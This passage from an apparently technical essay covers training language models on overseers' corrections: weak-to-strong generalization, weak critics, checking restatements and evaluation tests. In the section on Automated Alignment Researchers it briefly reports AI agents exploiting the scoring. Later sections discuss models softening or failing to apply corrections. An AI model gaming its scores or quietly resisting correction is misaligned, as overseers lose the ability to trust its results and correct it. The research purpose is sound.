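The minimal edit improves the answer whenever q is above one half, while the full rewrite makes it worse even when q is 1. A critique that names only the disputed claim has the same advantage as the minimal edit if the model changes only that claim in response.

This arithmetic assumes that the model learns whatever the overseer writes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether it does. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They scored the result by the performance gap recovered:

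gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

A score of 0 means that the strong model is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that the supervisor's errors did not reduce the strong model's accuracy. If the supervisor is 60 per cent accurate, and the strong model reaches 75 per cent when trained on the supervisor's labels and 90 per cent when trained on correct ones, the score is 0.5.

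Across 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained by a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Strong models usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to judging corrections.

The strong models also learned some of their supervisors' errors. When the gap in ability was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the model had seen all the data once. Burns and colleagues reduced this imitation of errors with a loss that rewards the strong model for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the new loss raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent.

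That remedy pulls a model towards its own beliefs, which helps when the model is right and the overseer is wrong. It does harm when the overseer is correcting something the model is confidently wrong about, as with the cold mountain air. A KL penalty has a similar effect, and neither method distinguishes between the two cases.

These experiments used labels, which contain none of the supervisor's prose. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, and early tests suggested that students generalise better when the errors are hard to imitate. An overseer's misconceptions and habits of phrasing are easy to imitate because they recur across texts. This suggests that weak overseers' rewrites would do more harm than weak labels, but that is an inference from the label experiments.

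Later work has mostly tried to use weak labels more selectively. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that the result depends on the weak model's accuracy and calibration, and that training too long can make it worse. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the weak model's internal activations to predict which of its labels are correct, and trains the strong model only on those. The results come close to those from training on correct labels. A developer could filter an AI overseer's corrections in the same way, but not a human's, because the method requires access to the overseer's internal activations.

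In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap between two small Qwen models. Claude agents working on the same problem reached 97 per cent after five further days. The agents also exploited the scoring in ways Anthropic had not foreseen. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results disappeared in production. A high score on one pair of models is therefore a poor guide to how well a method will work elsewhere.

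### Weak critics

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, tested the idea that a weak overseer should criticise a stronger model's answers instead of giving its own. A model with 3.8 billion parameters criticised the answers of a model with 14 billion, which then revised them. The table gives the percentage of problems that the stronger model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

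| What guided the revision | Graduate-level science questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| A critique of the same answer | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| A critique taken at random from the attempts | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| A critique that had turned a right answer wrong, where one existed | 83.3 | 88.0 |

Misleading critiques eliminated the benefit on the science questions but preserved more than three quarters of it on instructions. Much of the improvement on instructions therefore probably comes from getting a second try. Having the model revise without a critique would have settled the matter, but the researchers did not do this.

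The critiques then served as context for a self-teacher. Average accuracy on instructions rose from 61.6 to 68.7 per cent. On science questions, with a different pair of models, it rose from 38.2 to a peak of 42.7 per cent but ended at 39.3. A weak critic can evidently write text that helps a stronger model. But a weak overseer could not have run this procedure alone, because the training kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct, and someone had to know the correct answers.

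There are strong theoretical reasons to ask a weaker overseer for critiques or small edits, and modest experimental support for doing so. There is little reason to use SFT on the overseer's full rewrites instead, unless the developer wants the overseer's style. Critiques suit a self-teacher particularly well, since Kara and Ersoy got their best results from critiques that followed the model's own steps. Small edits suit preference comparisons or a loss restricted to the changed words, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that revisions made better preference pairs than fresh answers did.

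### Who checks the restatement?

A model that restates a correction decides, in effect, how much of it to keep. It could drop the point about pressure, or soften it:

> Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air there is colder and thinner. That is why pasta takes longer to cook at altitude.

This mentions thin air, so a careless check would pass it, but it still blames the cold.

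*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measured the percentage of cases in which a model fixed a fault when it rewrote an answer. The researchers planted faults in some answers and took others from naturalistic data.

| Model and data | Without the feedback | With the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, planted faults | 86.3 | 95.6 |
| Small model, planted faults | 42.7 | 77.9 |
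| Large model, naturalistic data | 70 | 89 |
| Small model, naturalistic data | 26 | 53 |

After reading what was wrong, the large model left 11 per cent of issues in the naturalistic data unresolved, and the small one left 47 per cent. If these failures got into the training data, the developer would be training the model on its old mistakes as if they were corrected answers. *Feedback Friction* (2025) ruled out overconfidence and familiarity with the data as explanations for this kind of resistance to feedback in older models, including Claude 3.7.

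These experiments show that models fail to apply corrections, but not that they choose which ones to ignore. A model might be more likely to soften corrections that conflict with its training or its confident beliefs. This is conjecture, but if it is true, failures would cluster on certain subjects instead of being spread evenly, which would affect how a developer checks for them.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 restatements, and the overseer needs two minutes to compare each with its correction. Checking them all would take about 3,300 hours, while checking a random sample of 300 would take ten. If all 300 keep the point of the correction, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the overall failure rate is below 1 per cent. But if the model loses the point of every correction on one subject, and that subject makes up one correction in 1,000, there is a 74 per cent chance that the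 sample contains none of them. The developer should therefore sample separately from the subjects that matter most, and check every correction in a small, critical group.

A second model can check the restatements first and send doubtful cases to the overseer. It should be a different model from the one that wrote the restatement, since two copies of the same model may miss the same errors. The overseer could also write a short test with each correction, such as "Does the answer give lower pressure, and not cold, as the cause?" Writing the test takes little extra time, and anyone can apply it to every restatement. It is an open question whether such tests catch softened judgements as well as dropped facts.

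Discarding examples that fail a check tends to remove the hardest cases. When Meta kept only the coding answers that got a perfect score from its automatic judge, it lost a disproportionate number of difficult problems, and benchmark results fell. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the team then revised answers to some of the hardest problems until the answers passed.

Giving the correction to a self-teacher as context avoids the need to check a restatement, but a restatement is at least something an overseer can read.

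### Testing what the model absorbed

The developer has to judge each route by what the model writes without the correction, not by the training loss or by how probable the overseer's text has become.

| Test | Example | Good result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same prompt without the correction | Why does pasta take so long to cook in the mountains? | More answers cite pressure | "Up high" and "spaghetti" appear, but the cold remains |
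| A paraphrased prompt | Why is my penne still hard after ten minutes at the ski hut? | About the same increase | The increase disappears |
| A different question that needs the same fact | Why is a pressure cooker fast? | Answers explain how pressure affects boiling | No change, or worse explanations |
| A question to which the correction is irrelevant | Why is an electric car quiet? | No change | Answers mention thin air |
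| Unrelated abilities | School mathematics, refusals of dangerous requests | No change | Scores fall |

The first four tests need many samples per prompt and a judge that grades answers by their meaning. With 200 answers, an observed share of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points. A developer who is evaluating a training method instead of a single correction learns more from a few samples on each of many corrections, because some facts are much easier to teach than others. The developer should also keep some corrections out of training and use their prompts to test whether the method improves the model more generally.

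The same measurements are essential before training, because a high score afterwards may have little to do with the corrections. In the study of user feedback, the large model resolved 70 per cent of the naturalistic issues without reading the feedback. Comparing the trained model with a second copy, trained for as long on its own uncorrected answers, would show how much of any change comes from further training alone.

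To separate wording from content, a developer can count both how often the model uses the overseer's distinctive phrases and how often its answers make the correction's point. Jeong and colleagues found that clinicians' ungrounded edits taught models to make unsupported claims, so when a correction depends on information missing from the prompt, the developer should test whether the model makes the claim anyway. For example, the developer can ask about pasta without giving an altitude and count how often the model volunteers "92 °C".

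With a weak overseer, the developer also needs to know whether the model has learned to correct itself or merely to agree. Burns and colleagues measured how often the strong model repeated its supervisor's answer when that answer was wrong. A similar test for corrections would use questions whose answers the developer knows and the overseer doesn't, and compare how often the model adopts right and wrong corrections. A model that adopts 80 per cent of the right corrections is imitating the overseer if it also adopts 75 per cent of the wrong ones, but is using the corrections together with what it already knows if it adopts only 20 per cent of the wrong ones.

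*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) reports learning and forgetting separately, as such an evaluation should. In its experiments with feedback as context, either GPT-5 mini or the model in training wrote the feedback. At the best settings, using the model's own feedback raised performance on the new task as much as the best SFT run did, and caused no forgetting. In some versions the feedback writer could also see a reference answer, so the information may not have come from the model itself. A single combined score would have hidden whether a method teaches as much as SFT without causing forgetting, or teaches less but also causes less forgetting.
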